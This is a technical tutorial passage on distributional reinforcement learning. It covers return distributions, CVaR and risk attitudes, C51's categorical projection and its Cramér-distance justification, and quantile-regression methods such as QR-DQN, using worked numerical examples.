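# Learning return distributions in artificial agents, and what it does to their attitude to risk

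## What are a return distribution and a risk attitude?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Most methods predict the average total reward that will follow each available action. Distributional reinforcement learning instead predicts all the totals that could follow and the probability of each. Two actions can have the same average but very different risks, and only the full distribution of totals shows the difference. A designer can use it to build an agent that avoids risk or one that takes it. Many agents, though, learn the distribution and still choose by the average.

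### Agents, rewards and returns

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its current situation (such as the position of the pieces on a board, or a robot's location and speed), and selects an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, a number that the agent seeks to maximise over time. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy can involve chance. In a given state, for example, the agent might pick one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time.

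The return is the total reward an agent collects from some point on. It is a better guide to choosing actions than the next reward alone, because a chess move that gives up a piece can win the game. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the return if it comes at once, 9 if it comes after one step and 8.1 after two.

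Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as a random quantity *Z* and the value as its expectation *Q*:

$$Z^{\pi}(x,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(x_t,a_t),\qquad Q^{\pi}(x,a)=\mathbb{E}\,[Z^{\pi}(x,a)]$$

Here the agent starts in state *x*, takes action *a*, and follows policy π from then on. The value is the average return the agent would get if it could start from the same point many times. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes the agent's task in the standard formulation as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

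### What the average leaves out

Suppose an agent makes one choice and then the task ends. The action Safe gives a return of 5 for certain. The action Risky gives 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Safe has a value of 5 and Risky has a value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so an agent that maximises expected return takes Risky.

Risky has an expected return of 7, although no single play gives 7. An action that gave 7 every time would have the same expected return, so a standard value-learning agent would store the same prediction for both. Their return distributions differ, because a return distribution lists each possible return with its probability. Risky's is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, while Safe's is 5 with probability 1.

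With more than one step the list grows, and it starts to depend on what the agent does later. Suppose the same choice comes up twice, the second draw is independent of the first, and γ = 0.9. An agent that takes Risky both times gets one of four returns:

- 19, with probability 0.81, if both plays win (10 + 9);
- −8, with probability 0.09, if only the second play loses (10 − 18);
- −11, with probability 0.09, if only the first play loses (−20 + 9);
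- −38, with probability 0.01, if both lose (−20 − 18).

The mean is 13.3. An agent that takes Risky first and Safe second gets 14.5 with probability 0.9 and −15.5 with probability 0.1, for a mean of 11.5. Both agents take the same first action in the same state, but their return distributions differ because their policies differ afterwards. A return distribution is therefore defined for a particular state, action and policy.

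Bellemare and his co-authors trace the randomness in the return to three sources: the reward, the next state and action, and the return that follows from them. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, also include the approximations in the agent's representation of its situation and the chaotic nature of physical interaction. If an agent cannot distinguish two states that lead to different returns, the difference will look random to it, even in a deterministic environment.

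### Quantiles and CVaR

The quantile of a return distribution at level τ is the smallest return *y* for which the probability of getting *y* or less is at least τ. Every quantile of Safe is 5. Risky's quantile is −20 at levels up to and including 0.1, and 10 at higher levels, so its median, the quantile at 0.5, is 10.

A single quantile has a weakness as a measure of danger, because it doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes below it are. Risky's quantile at 0.2 is 10, and it would still be 10 if the bad outcome were −2,000.

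Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, repairs this by averaging over the whole tail. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes CVaR at level α as the expected return in the worst α-fraction of outcomes. For Risky the sum is short. The worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of losses, so the CVaR is −20 at α = 0.1 and at every smaller α. For a larger α, the worst fraction contains all of the losses (probability 0.1) and then enough of the wins to fill it up (probability α − 0.1):

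$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\text{Risky})=\frac{0.1\times(-20)+(\alpha-0.1)\times 10}{\alpha}=10-\frac{3}{\alpha}\qquad(\alpha\ge 0.1)$$

Safe has a CVaR of 5 at every level. An agent that chooses the action with the higher CVaR therefore switches actions at α = 0.6, where the other action's CVaR, 10 − 3/0.6, is also 5.

| α | CVaR of Risky | CVaR of Safe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −20 | 5 | Safe |
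| 0.1 | −20 | 5 | Safe |
| 0.3 | 0 | 5 | Safe |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | Safe |
| 0.6 | 5 | 5 | either |
| 0.8 | 6.25 | 5 | Risky |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | Risky |

At α = 1, the "worst fraction" includes every outcome, so CVaR equals the ordinary mean, which is the usual objective. As α decreases toward 0, CVaR averages over a smaller fraction of the worst outcomes and approaches the value of the worst case.

There is a second way to write CVaR, which optimisation methods often use. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, define it for losses, so that a larger number is worse. With the sign turned round to suit returns, their definition reads:

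$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-Z)^{+}\big]\right\}$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the largest value of η − s/α over all thresholds η, where s is the average amount by which the return falls short of η, counting zero whenever the return exceeds it. For Risky with α above 0.1, the best threshold is 10. The return falls 30 short of it one time in ten, so the average shortfall is 3 and CVaR is 10 − 3/α. With α below 0.1, the best threshold is −20. The return never falls short of it, so CVaR is −20.

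A common definition of CVaR, "the average return given that the return is at or below the α-quantile", can give the wrong answer when returns are discrete. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state it only for continuous variables. For Risky at α = 0.6, the quantile is 10, so every outcome qualifies and the definition gives 7. The correct answer is 5, because only part of the probability on 10 belongs in the worst 60%. Other names for CVaR include expected shortfall and average value-at-risk.

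### Risk attitudes

Dabney and his co-authors take "risk" to mean uncertainty over possible outcomes, and they call a policy risk-sensitive if it depends on more than the mean of those outcomes. A risk-neutral agent ranks actions by the mean alone. A risk-averse agent puts extra weight on bad outcomes, and a risk-seeking agent puts extra weight on good ones. The weighting can come, for example, from a utility function that transforms returns nonlinearly or a distortion function that reweights the quantiles. Choosing by CVaR with α below 1 is one form of risk aversion.

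Risk attitudes are easiest to tell apart when the options have equal means. Rawat's example is a choice between a sure 100 and a coin flip for 0 or 200. An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between them. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare a certain 50 with a 5% chance of 1,000 and otherwise nothing. Both options average 50, but most people, they write, take the certain 50. An agent that chooses by CVaR also takes it at any α below 1, because CVaR then leaves out some of the best outcomes, which lowers the lottery's average below 50 but doesn't change the sure payment.

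Because Safe and Risky have different means, a single choice between them is weaker evidence of an agent's risk attitude. An agent that takes Risky may be risk-neutral or mildly risk-averse, because at α = 0.7 the CVaR of Risky is about 5.7, which is still more than 5. An agent that takes Safe gives up 2 on average each time but never loses 20. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a loss of 20 would mean to whoever bears it. Detecting a risk-seeking agent requires a higher return from Safe. If Safe returned 8, it would exceed the mean of Risky and a risk-neutral agent would take it, but an agent that averaged only the best half of outcomes would still take Risky, which it would value at 10.

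CVaR concentrates on one tail. An older criterion works on the whole distribution through an exponential, with a parameter λ that sets the attitude:

$$J=-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda Z}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[Z]-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)\quad\text{for small }\lambda$$

When λ is positive, the criterion penalises spread, which makes the agent risk-averse. When λ is negative, it rewards spread. Risky has a variance of 81 (a standard deviation of 9), so under the approximation the agent switches from Risky to Safe near λ = 0.05. Under the exact formula it switches earlier, near 0.037, because the exponential gives extra weight to Risky's rare bad outcome, while variance treats deviations above and below the mean alike.

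### What a return distribution does not cover

An agent can face two kinds of uncertainty, and the return distribution describes only the first. Intrinsic uncertainty is randomness in outcomes that remains however much the agent learns. After a million plays of Risky, the agent knows the odds almost exactly, but the next play may still yield 10 or −20. Parametric uncertainty is uncertainty in the agent's estimates, which more data would reduce. After five plays of Risky, there is a 59% chance that the agent has won every time and so has no evidence that the loss exists.

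Bellemare and colleagues stress that their distribution describes the intrinsic randomness of the agent's interactions, not uncertainty about the environment. So if the five-play agent simply fits the outcomes in its data, it learns that Risky pays 10 for certain. The CVaR of a certain 10 is 10 at every α, so the agent would still choose Risky at its most cautious setting.

### Where the ideas came from

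Operations researchers worked on these questions decades before machine learning researchers did. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, gave procedures for finding the best policy under the exponential criterion, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit that paper with founding and naming the field. Jaquette (1973), in *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion*, ranked policies by the successive moments of the discounted return. He put the highest mean first, then broke ties by the smallest average square, then the largest average cube, and so on. He described this as equivalent to being slightly risk-averse. Such an agent takes Risky for its higher mean and is cautious only when the means are equal. Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, derived formulae for the variance and higher moments of the return, and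 discussed the obstacles to building the variance into an algorithm that trades off the mean against the standard deviation. In 2010 Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Nonparametric Return Distribution Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the recursive formula for the expected return to the whole distribution and estimated it from samples. Morimura, Hachiya and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, which also dates from 2010 but was posted later, estimated the density of returns with a parametric model. Risk management motivated both papers. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued instead that the distribution, which reinforcement learning had so far used for special purposes, deserved a central role in learning itself. Their algorithm, C51, learned a return distribution for every action, chose among the actions by the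 mean, and outperformed all earlier improvements to DQN, a well-known neural-network agent, on a set of 57 Atari games. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland published a textbook on the field, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, in 2023.

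## How can an agent learn a whole distribution from its own predictions?

An agent never observes a return distribution directly, because each run through a task yields only one return, and in a long task that return comes late. An agent could store finished returns and count how often each one occurs, but most methods learn from single steps. They combine the reward just received with the agent's own prediction for the next state, which stands in for the rewards still to come. Bellemare and colleagues describe this with a phrase from the textbook authors Sutton and Barto, "learn a guess from a guess". Researchers had long used this method to learn average returns. It also works for whole distributions, though the guarantees weaken once the agent starts to change its policy.

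### From a number to a distribution

The method rests on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the expected reward and the discounted value of what follows:

$$Q^{\pi}(x,a)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,a)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q^{\pi}(X',A')]$$

Here *X′* is the next state and *A′* is the action that the policy π takes there. Temporal-difference learning turns the equation into an update. After a step that pays reward *r* and leads to state *x′*, where the policy picks *a′*, the agent moves its old estimate a fraction β of the way towards a target:

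$$Q(x,a)\leftarrow Q(x,a)+\beta\,\big[\,r+\gamma Q(x',a')-Q(x,a)\,\big]$$

Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the estimate for the next state and action is 5, and γ = 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With β = 0.1, the estimate rises from 4 to 4.15.

The distributional version drops the expectations:

$$Z^{\pi}(x,a)\overset{D}{=}R(x,a)+\gamma\,Z^{\pi}(X',A')$$

The *D* over the equals sign means the two sides have the same distribution. The right-hand side combines three sources of randomness (the reward, the transition and the return that follows), which Bellemare and colleagues assume to be independent.

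When an agent plays Risky twice, adding each possible first reward (10 or −20) to each possible discounted second return (9 or −18) gives the four totals listed earlier. In that example, the second play always followed the first. If the task had a 50% chance of ending after the first play, the distribution would be a mixture of the same four totals at half their probabilities, plus 10 with probability 0.45 and −20 with probability 0.05.

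The distributional Bellman operator applies this calculation to every state and action at once, turning the agent's current set of predicted distributions into a new set. An agent that knew all the probabilities in its environment could apply the operator repeatedly. The question is whether its predictions would converge to the true distributions.

### Why the predictions converge for a fixed policy

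To say that one distribution is getting closer to another, we need a distance between them. Bellemare and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which compares the two distributions quantile by quantile:

$$d_p(F,G)=\left(\int_0^1\big|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\big|^p\,du\right)^{1/p}$$

*F*<sup>−1</sup>(*u*) is the quantile of the first distribution at level *u*. With *p* = 1, the distance is the average gap between matching quantiles. Equivalently, it is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. To turn Risky into Safe, a tenth of the probability must move 25 units, from −20 to 5, and the rest must move 5 units, from 10 to 5. The distance is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 5 = 7. Larger values of *p* give long moves more weight, and at *p* = 2 the distance is about 9.2.

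For a fixed policy, the operator shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of predictions to at most γ times its previous size. To prove this, suppose the two sets are at most *D* apart at every state and action. The update first mixes the predictions in each set over the same next states and actions with the same probabilities, which leaves the results at most *D* apart. It then multiplies all returns by γ, which shrinks the gaps to at most γ*D*. Finally, it adds the same independent reward to both sides, which cannot widen the gaps.

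The true return distributions satisfy the distributional Bellman equation, so the update leaves them unchanged. If one of the two sets is the true one, the other must move towards it, wherever it started. With γ = 0.9, 22 updates cut the largest error by more than 90%. The mean, the variance and all the higher moments converge too.

Whether the operator is a contraction depends on how we measure the distance between distributions. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. A certain return of 0 and a certain return of 10 have a total variation of 1, the maximum. Discounting by 0.9 turns them into 0 and 9, which are closer on the number line but still have a total variation of 1. Bellemare and colleagues note that the operator is not a contraction in total variation, Kullback-Leibler divergence or Kolmogorov distance.

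### Why the guarantee fails when the policy changes

An agent that is trying to improve switches after each update to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest predicted mean in every state. The means still converge to the optimal values at the usual rate, because the mean of an updated distribution is exactly what the ordinary update would have produced from the old means.

The distributions may not get closer to the correct ones with each update. Bellemare and colleagues show this in an example with two states and no discounting. The first state always leads to the second and gives no reward. In the second state, action *a*<sub>1</sub> gives a reward of 0, and action *a*<sub>2</sub> gives 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability. Both actions end the task. Action *a*<sub>2</sub> is better because its mean reward is 0.01.

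Suppose the agent's predictions are all correct except that it predicts *a*<sub>2</sub> pays 0.99 or −1.01. That prediction is 0.02 from the truth in Wasserstein distance with *p* = 1, but its mean is −0.01, so *a*<sub>1</sub> now looks better. The next update therefore gives the first state a predicted return of 0 for certain, when the correct prediction is 1.01 or −0.99. These two predictions are 1 apart, so the update has multiplied the largest Wasserstein error by 50, although it has halved the largest error in the means, from 0.02 to 0.01.

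This error is temporary. The same update corrects the prediction for *a*<sub>2</sub>, and the next one corrects the prediction for the first state. More generally, if there is only one optimal policy, the best action in each state eventually has the highest predicted mean, so the greedy policy stops changing and the argument for a fixed policy applies again.

Ties between optimal actions are worse. If *a*<sub>2</sub> pays exactly 1 or −1 with equal probability, both actions have a mean of 0 and both are optimal. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by choosing *a*<sub>2</sub> whenever it predicts a certain 0 for the first state, and *a*<sub>1</sub> otherwise. If it currently predicts a certain 0, the next update changes that prediction to an equal chance of 1 or −1, the following update changes it back, and the cycle repeats forever. The mean stays at 0, so an agent that only needs the mean is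 unaffected, but the CVaR at α = 0.5 alternates between 0 and −1 with every update.

In general, the distributions approach the set that sequences of optimal policies can produce, which is larger than the set that fixed optimal policies can produce. Take a single state with a discount factor of ½, where one action always gives a reward of ½ and another gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Always taking the first action gives a return of exactly 1, and always taking the second gives a return spread evenly between 0 and 2. Taking the first action once and the second ever after gives a return spread evenly between ½ and 1½, which no fixed policy produces. All three distributions have a mean of 1.

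The tie-breaking rule above is contrived, and Bellemare and colleagues left open whether such behaviour arises in practice. They also proved that a consistent rule for ranking the tied policies gives the greedy update a unique fixed point, a single set of distributions that the update leaves unchanged. But they showed that the existence of a fixed point does not guarantee that the predictions converge. *One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later reported unstable predictions from a categorical method on a toy problem with infinitely many optimal policies. For planning with exact updates, however, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* shows that, under certain conditions, the objective that the designer is maximising converges even when the greedy update has no unique fixed point and no optimal return distribution exists.

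### How C51 works

A practical agent doesn't know the probabilities in its environment, and it can't store an arbitrary distribution. C51 therefore fixes a grid of 51 possible returns, called atoms, and learns a probability for each. The grid runs from −10 to 10, so neighbouring atoms are 0.4 apart. For every action, the network outputs 51 numbers θ<sub>i</sub>, one per atom. A softmax function turns them into probabilities *p*<sub>i</sub> by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing each result by the sum of all 51 results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

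C51 is a categorical method because it learns probabilities for a fixed grid of returns. Quantile methods instead fix the probabilities and learn the returns.

Training on one stored step, from state *x* and action *a* to reward *r* and next state *x′*, goes as follows.

1. For each action in *x′*, multiply each atom by its probability and add up the results. This gives the mean. Pick the action with the highest mean.
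2. Take the 51 probabilities for that action from a target network, which is a copy of the network that stays fixed while the agent learns from it.
3. Shrink every atom by the discount factor and shift it by the reward, so that atom *z*<sub>j</sub> moves to *r* + γ*z*<sub>j</sub>. Its probability moves with it. Clip any atom that lands outside the grid to the nearest end.
4. Project the result back onto the grid. Each moved atom usually lands between two grid atoms, and these share its probability, with the nearer one taking more.
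5. Adjust the network so that its probabilities for *x* and *a* come closer to the projected ones.

In symbols, the projected probability of atom *i* is

$$m_i=\sum_j\left[1-\frac{\big|[\,r+\gamma z_j\,]_{z_{\min}}^{z_{\max}}-z_i\big|}{\Delta z}\right]_0^1 p_j$$

where Δ*z* is the spacing of the grid and the brackets clip a number to the limits shown. The share of atom *i* falls in a straight line from 1, when a moved atom lands exactly on it, to 0, when the moved atom lands a full spacing away.

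For example, a much coarser grid might have atoms at 0, 5 and 10. The reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the target network puts all the probability for the next state on 5. The update moves that atom to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, a tenth of the way from 5 to 10, so the projection gives 0.9 of the probability to 5 and 0.1 to 10. The mean is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5, the same as before the projection.

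Rounding to the nearest atom would be simpler, but it would not preserve the mean. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step forever, so the true return is 10, and the prediction starts at 5. Each update produces a target of 5.5, which rounding would return to 5, so the prediction would never change. C51's projection instead moves a tenth of the probability on 5 up to 10 at each update, and the prediction converges to 10.

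The projection preserves the mean but not the rest of the distribution. The return of 5.5 was certain before the projection, and afterwards it has a standard deviation of 1.5. This doesn't affect an agent that maximises the mean, but one that chooses by CVaR at α = 0.1 would value the action at 5 instead of 5.5 because of a risk that the grid created. Bellemare and colleagues saw some of this artificial spread in their experiments. The Atari games they used are deterministic, yet the learned distributions were often close to bell curves instead of concentrating on one or two returns, which they attribute to discretising the effect of the discount. Other spread reflected real uncertainty for the agent. In Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on internal registers that the agent cannot see, and the predicted distribution had two peaks while the reward was pending.

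Step 5 uses the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=-\sum_i m_i\ln p_i$$

If the network currently predicts probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the atoms 0, 5 and 10, and the projected target is 0, 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is about 0.62, compared with about 0.33 if the prediction matched the target. The slope of the loss with respect to each θ<sub>i</sub> is *p*<sub>i</sub> − *m*<sub>i</sub>, so a training step raises the output for 5 and lowers the outputs for 0 and 10. Bellemare and colleagues point out that this makes the problem an ordinary classification task, with atoms as the classes.

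The convergence proof uses the Wasserstein distance, but an agent that learns by minimising this distance to samples may not learn the true distribution. For example, an action might return 0 or 10 with equal probability. Each sample is then either a certain 0 or a certain 10, and the agent would adjust its prediction to reduce the distance to whichever it saw. For *p* = 1, the average distance to the samples is 5 if the agent predicts the true distribution, but it's also 5 if the agent predicts a certain 5, a certain 0, or anything else between 0 and 10, so minimising it doesn't favour the true distribution. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its average over many samples is lowest when the prediction equals the average of the targets, which here is half on 0 and half on 10.

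### How the Cramér distance justifies the projection

C51 therefore used a projection and a loss that its own theory did not cover. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) supplied part of the missing theory. It first showed that when the projection follows the Bellman update, the combined step is in general no longer a contraction in the Wasserstein distance for any *p* above 1. It then used the Cramér distance instead, which compares cumulative distribution functions. These functions give, for each return *y*, the probability of getting *y* or less.

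$$\ell_2(F,G)=\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(y)-G(y)\big)^2\,dy\right)^{1/2}$$

For Safe and Risky, the two functions differ by 0.1 between −20 and 5, and by 0.9 between 5 and 10. The integral of the squared difference is 25 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.3, and the distance is its square root, about 2.1. Integrating the absolute difference instead gives 7, the Wasserstein distance for *p* = 1.

The squaring is what singles out C51's projection. Go back to the certain return of 5.5 and the grid of 0, 5 and 10, and suppose we put probability *q* on 10 and the rest on 5. The squared Cramér distance from the target is

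$$0.5\,(1-q)^2+4.5\,q^2$$

which is smallest at *q* = 0.1, the share that C51 assigns. The Wasserstein distance with *p* = 1 would be 0.5(1 − *q*) + 4.5*q*, which is smallest at *q* = 0. That is rounding to the nearest atom, the rule that got stuck at 5. Rowland and colleagues proved the general result: C51's projection, which its inventors had introduced as a heuristic, always finds the grid distribution closest to the target in Cramér distance.

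Projecting in this way never moves two distributions further apart. The Bellman update brings them closer, because discounting scales the horizontal axis by γ without changing the heights of the functions, so the integral is multiplied by γ and the distance by √γ. Together the two steps form a contraction with factor √γ, so for a fixed policy the predictions converge to a unique limit on the grid.

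That limit is not quite the true distribution. If all true returns lie within the grid, the squared Cramér distance between the two is at most

$$\frac{\Delta z}{1-\gamma}$$

so a finer grid gives a better guarantee. The guarantee is weak for long-horizon tasks, though. With C51's spacing of 0.4 it is 4 at γ = 0.9 and 40 at γ = 0.99, while no two distributions between −10 and 10 can have a squared distance above 20. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but at γ = 0.99 the bound can't tell us so.

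Rowland and colleagues also proved convergence when the agent learns from samples and keeps a separate prediction for every state and action. If the policy changes during learning, the proof requires a unique optimal policy and targets that stay inside the grid. The proof also replaces the cross-entropy step with a simpler one that mixes a little of each target into the old prediction. They left open whether the cross-entropy version converges. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) proves convergence for a cross-entropy form of temporal-difference learning, but that method predicts future states, not returns.

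More recent theory asks how fast the mixing version learns. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, study an agent with a fixed policy, rewards between 0 and 1, and updates to one state at a time. To bring the Cramér error below ε, the number of updates it needs grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{1}{\rho_{\min}\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

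where ρ<sub>min</sub> is the share of updates that goes to the least-visited state. Halving the error takes four times as many updates, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a hundred times as many. Kaya and Hashemi prove that no method can improve on the leading term. In the Wasserstein distance with *p* = 1, the rate matches that of ordinary temporal-difference learning, so for a fixed policy the whole distribution needs about as much experience as the mean alone. The result does assume a fine grid. Even for the loosest error it covers, ε = 1 at γ = 0.9, it calls for about 400 atoms.

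### The cost of a fixed range

C51 trained at roughly 75% of the speed of DQN, the agent it was built on. The designer must also choose the ends of the grid before training, and may not know how large the returns in a new task will be. Bellemare and colleagues settled on −10 and 10 after preliminary experiments on five games.

The projection preserves the mean only for returns that land inside the grid. On C51's grid, Risky's loss of −20 becomes −10, so the agent learns a mean of 8 instead of 7, and a CVaR at α = 0.1 of −10 instead of −20. If the loss were −2,000, the agent would learn exactly the same distribution and would still prefer Risky to Safe, although Risky's true mean would be −191. CVaR therefore can't reflect how bad the tail is when the grid is too narrow to include it.

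Widening the grid also has a drawback, because the same number of atoms must then cover a larger range of returns. In Bellemare and colleagues' training games, too few atoms could lead to poor play.

Designers still accept the trade-off. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes categorical predictions as widely adopted in critics, the parts of agents that predict returns and guide improvements to the policy, and cites two recent agents that use them, SimbaV2 and BRC. In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots to manipulate objects. Their critic has 101 atoms and uses C51's projection and loss, but the next action comes from the agent's current policy, whereas C51 chooses the action with the highest mean.

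Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn the range as it trains. They argue that no single range suits the whole of training, because an early, clumsy policy and a final, skilled one can earn very different returns. Their method, DySEL, minimises a sum of three terms:

$$w\,\max\big(|v_{\min}|,|v_{\max}|\big)+\frac{1}{w}\,(\text{cross-entropy})+\lambda\,(\text{leaked probability}-\text{tolerance})$$

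The first term, weighted by *w*, penalises a wide range. The second is the usual loss. The third penalises targets that extend past the ends of the range, and its weight λ rises during training while the amount outside exceeds the tolerance. Both penalties are necessary. When Chang and colleagues removed the first, the range grew without limit, because a wide enough range puts every target in the same bin and makes the classification trivial. When they removed the third, the range became too narrow on tasks where it needed to grow.

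They compared DySEL with a version that had a fixed range of −100 to 100, on 11 simulated movement tasks with 10 training runs per task. The two did about equally well on most tasks, and DySEL did clearly better on some that involve controlling a humanoid body. On some tasks the learned range settled almost at once, and on others it kept growing. Fixing the range from the start at DySEL's final range worked well on two tasks, but not on tasks where the range needed to widen gradually.

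DySEL still needs tuning, because the best *w* depends on the task. The range it learns is also almost symmetric around zero, which wastes half the bins if all returns are positive. A larger limitation for risk is that DySEL builds on HL-Gauss, which blurs a single target value into a bell curve across the bins and trains the network to match that curve. The designer's settings determine the curve's width, so HL-Gauss does not model the return distribution. A range that covers the blurred averages could still leave out a rare loss of −2,000.

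## How do quantile methods work, and does the brain do something similar?

In quantile methods, the agent learns an estimate of the return at each of several fixed quantile levels, such as 0.1 or 0.5. The estimates can move to wherever the returns are, so these methods don't need C51's preset range of returns.

### Learning one quantile

To estimate the quantile at level τ, the agent keeps a single number *q* and adjusts it after each sampled return *z*:

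$$q\leftarrow\begin{cases}q+\beta\,\tau & \text{if } z>q\\ q-\beta\,(1-\tau) & \text{if } z<q\end{cases}$$

Here β sets the step size. The size of the error doesn't matter, only its direction, so a sample one unit below the estimate lowers it by as much as a sample a thousand units below.

Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that a sample lands below *q*. The average move is then

$$\beta\,\big[\tau\,(1-F(q))-(1-\tau)\,F(q)\big]=\beta\,\big[\tau-F(q)\big]$$

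On average, the estimate rises when less than a fraction τ of the samples lie below it and falls when more do. It settles at the τ-quantile, where *F*(*q*) = τ.

For example, an action's return might be equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, a sample above the estimate raises it by 0.01, and a sample below lowers it by 0.09. If the estimate starts at 4, 40% of samples fall below it, and the average move is 0.6 × 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.09 = −0.03. At 1, only 10% of samples fall below it, and the average move is 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.09 = 0. The estimate then fluctuates around 1, and smaller steps make the fluctuations smaller.

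Exactly a tenth of Risky's probability lies at −20 and the rest at 10. At level 0.1, the upward and downward moves therefore cancel on average anywhere between those two values, so the estimate wanders. It would settle at −20 at level 0.09 and at 10 at level 0.11.

The update is gradient descent on the quantile regression loss, where *u* = *z* − *q* is the error:

$$\rho_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau\,u & \text{if } u\ge 0\\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u<0\end{cases}$$

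*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) applied quantile regression, which economists had used for decades, to return distributions. It works where minimising the Wasserstein distance to samples can fail. If an action returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, half of all samples fall below any estimate between the two. That is too many for an estimate at level 0.25, which moves down to 0, and too few for one at level 0.75, which moves up to 10, so the two estimates together recover the distribution.

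### How QR-DQN works

Dabney and colleagues used this loss to build an agent, QR-DQN, that outputs *N* numbers for every action. Each number is a return with probability 1/*N*. They tried values of *N* from 10 to 200 and chose 200.

To pick the levels, divide the distribution into *N* slices of equal probability. The single number with the smallest average distance to the returns in a slice is the slice's median, so the levels are the midpoints of the slices:

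$$\hat\tau_i=\frac{2i-1}{2N}$$

With *N* = 5, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For the uniform return between 0 and 10, the estimates should settle at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. This set is closer to the true distribution, in Wasserstein distance with *p* = 1, than any other set of five equally likely returns.

For each stored step, the agent averages the *N* outputs for every action in the next state and picks the action *a*\* with the highest mean, just as C51 does. It then compares every current estimate with every target:

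$$\delta_{ij}=r+\gamma\,\theta_j(x',a^*)-\theta_i(x,a)$$

With *N* = 200, comparing every estimate with every target gives 40,000 errors. To update estimate *i*, the algorithm treats the 200 targets as equally likely samples and averages the quantile updates computed from them.

With *N* = 2, for example, the levels are 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose the predicted returns for the next state are 0 and 10, the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, so the targets are 1 and 10. The current estimates are 3 and 6, so each has one target below it and one above. The lower estimate changes by the average of +0.25β and −0.75β, or −0.25β. The upper one changes by the average of +0.75β and −0.25β, or +0.25β. If the targets stay fixed, the estimates move apart until they reach 1 and 10. The agent needs no projection and no preset range.

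Dabney and colleagues suspected that the loss would train a neural network poorly, because its slope stays the same size however small the error gets. They also tested a Huber version, which squares errors smaller than a threshold κ and treats larger ones as before. With κ = 1, it scored somewhat better on Atari games than the plain loss. The Huber version also changes what the agent learns. If an action returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the agent's estimate of the 0.25 quantile is 0 under the plain loss but 0.25 under the Huber loss. The effect is small when returns differ by much more than κ.

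For a fixed policy, the Bellman update and the choice of midpoints together form a contraction with factor γ, if we measure distance by the largest gap between matching quantiles. Dabney and colleagues also tested the method on a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway, with wind and random slips, so that the delay before reaching the goal had several likely values. They estimated the true distribution from 1,000 complete runs, then trained 32 quantile estimates for 10,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates approached the true distribution, and their mean converged as an ordinary value estimate does.

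On Risky, an ideal QR-DQN agent with 200 estimates puts 20 at −20 and 180 at 10, which gives the correct mean of 7. If the loss were 2,000 instead of 20, those 20 estimates would move to −2,000 and the mean would fall to −191, a change C51 would miss because of its grid.

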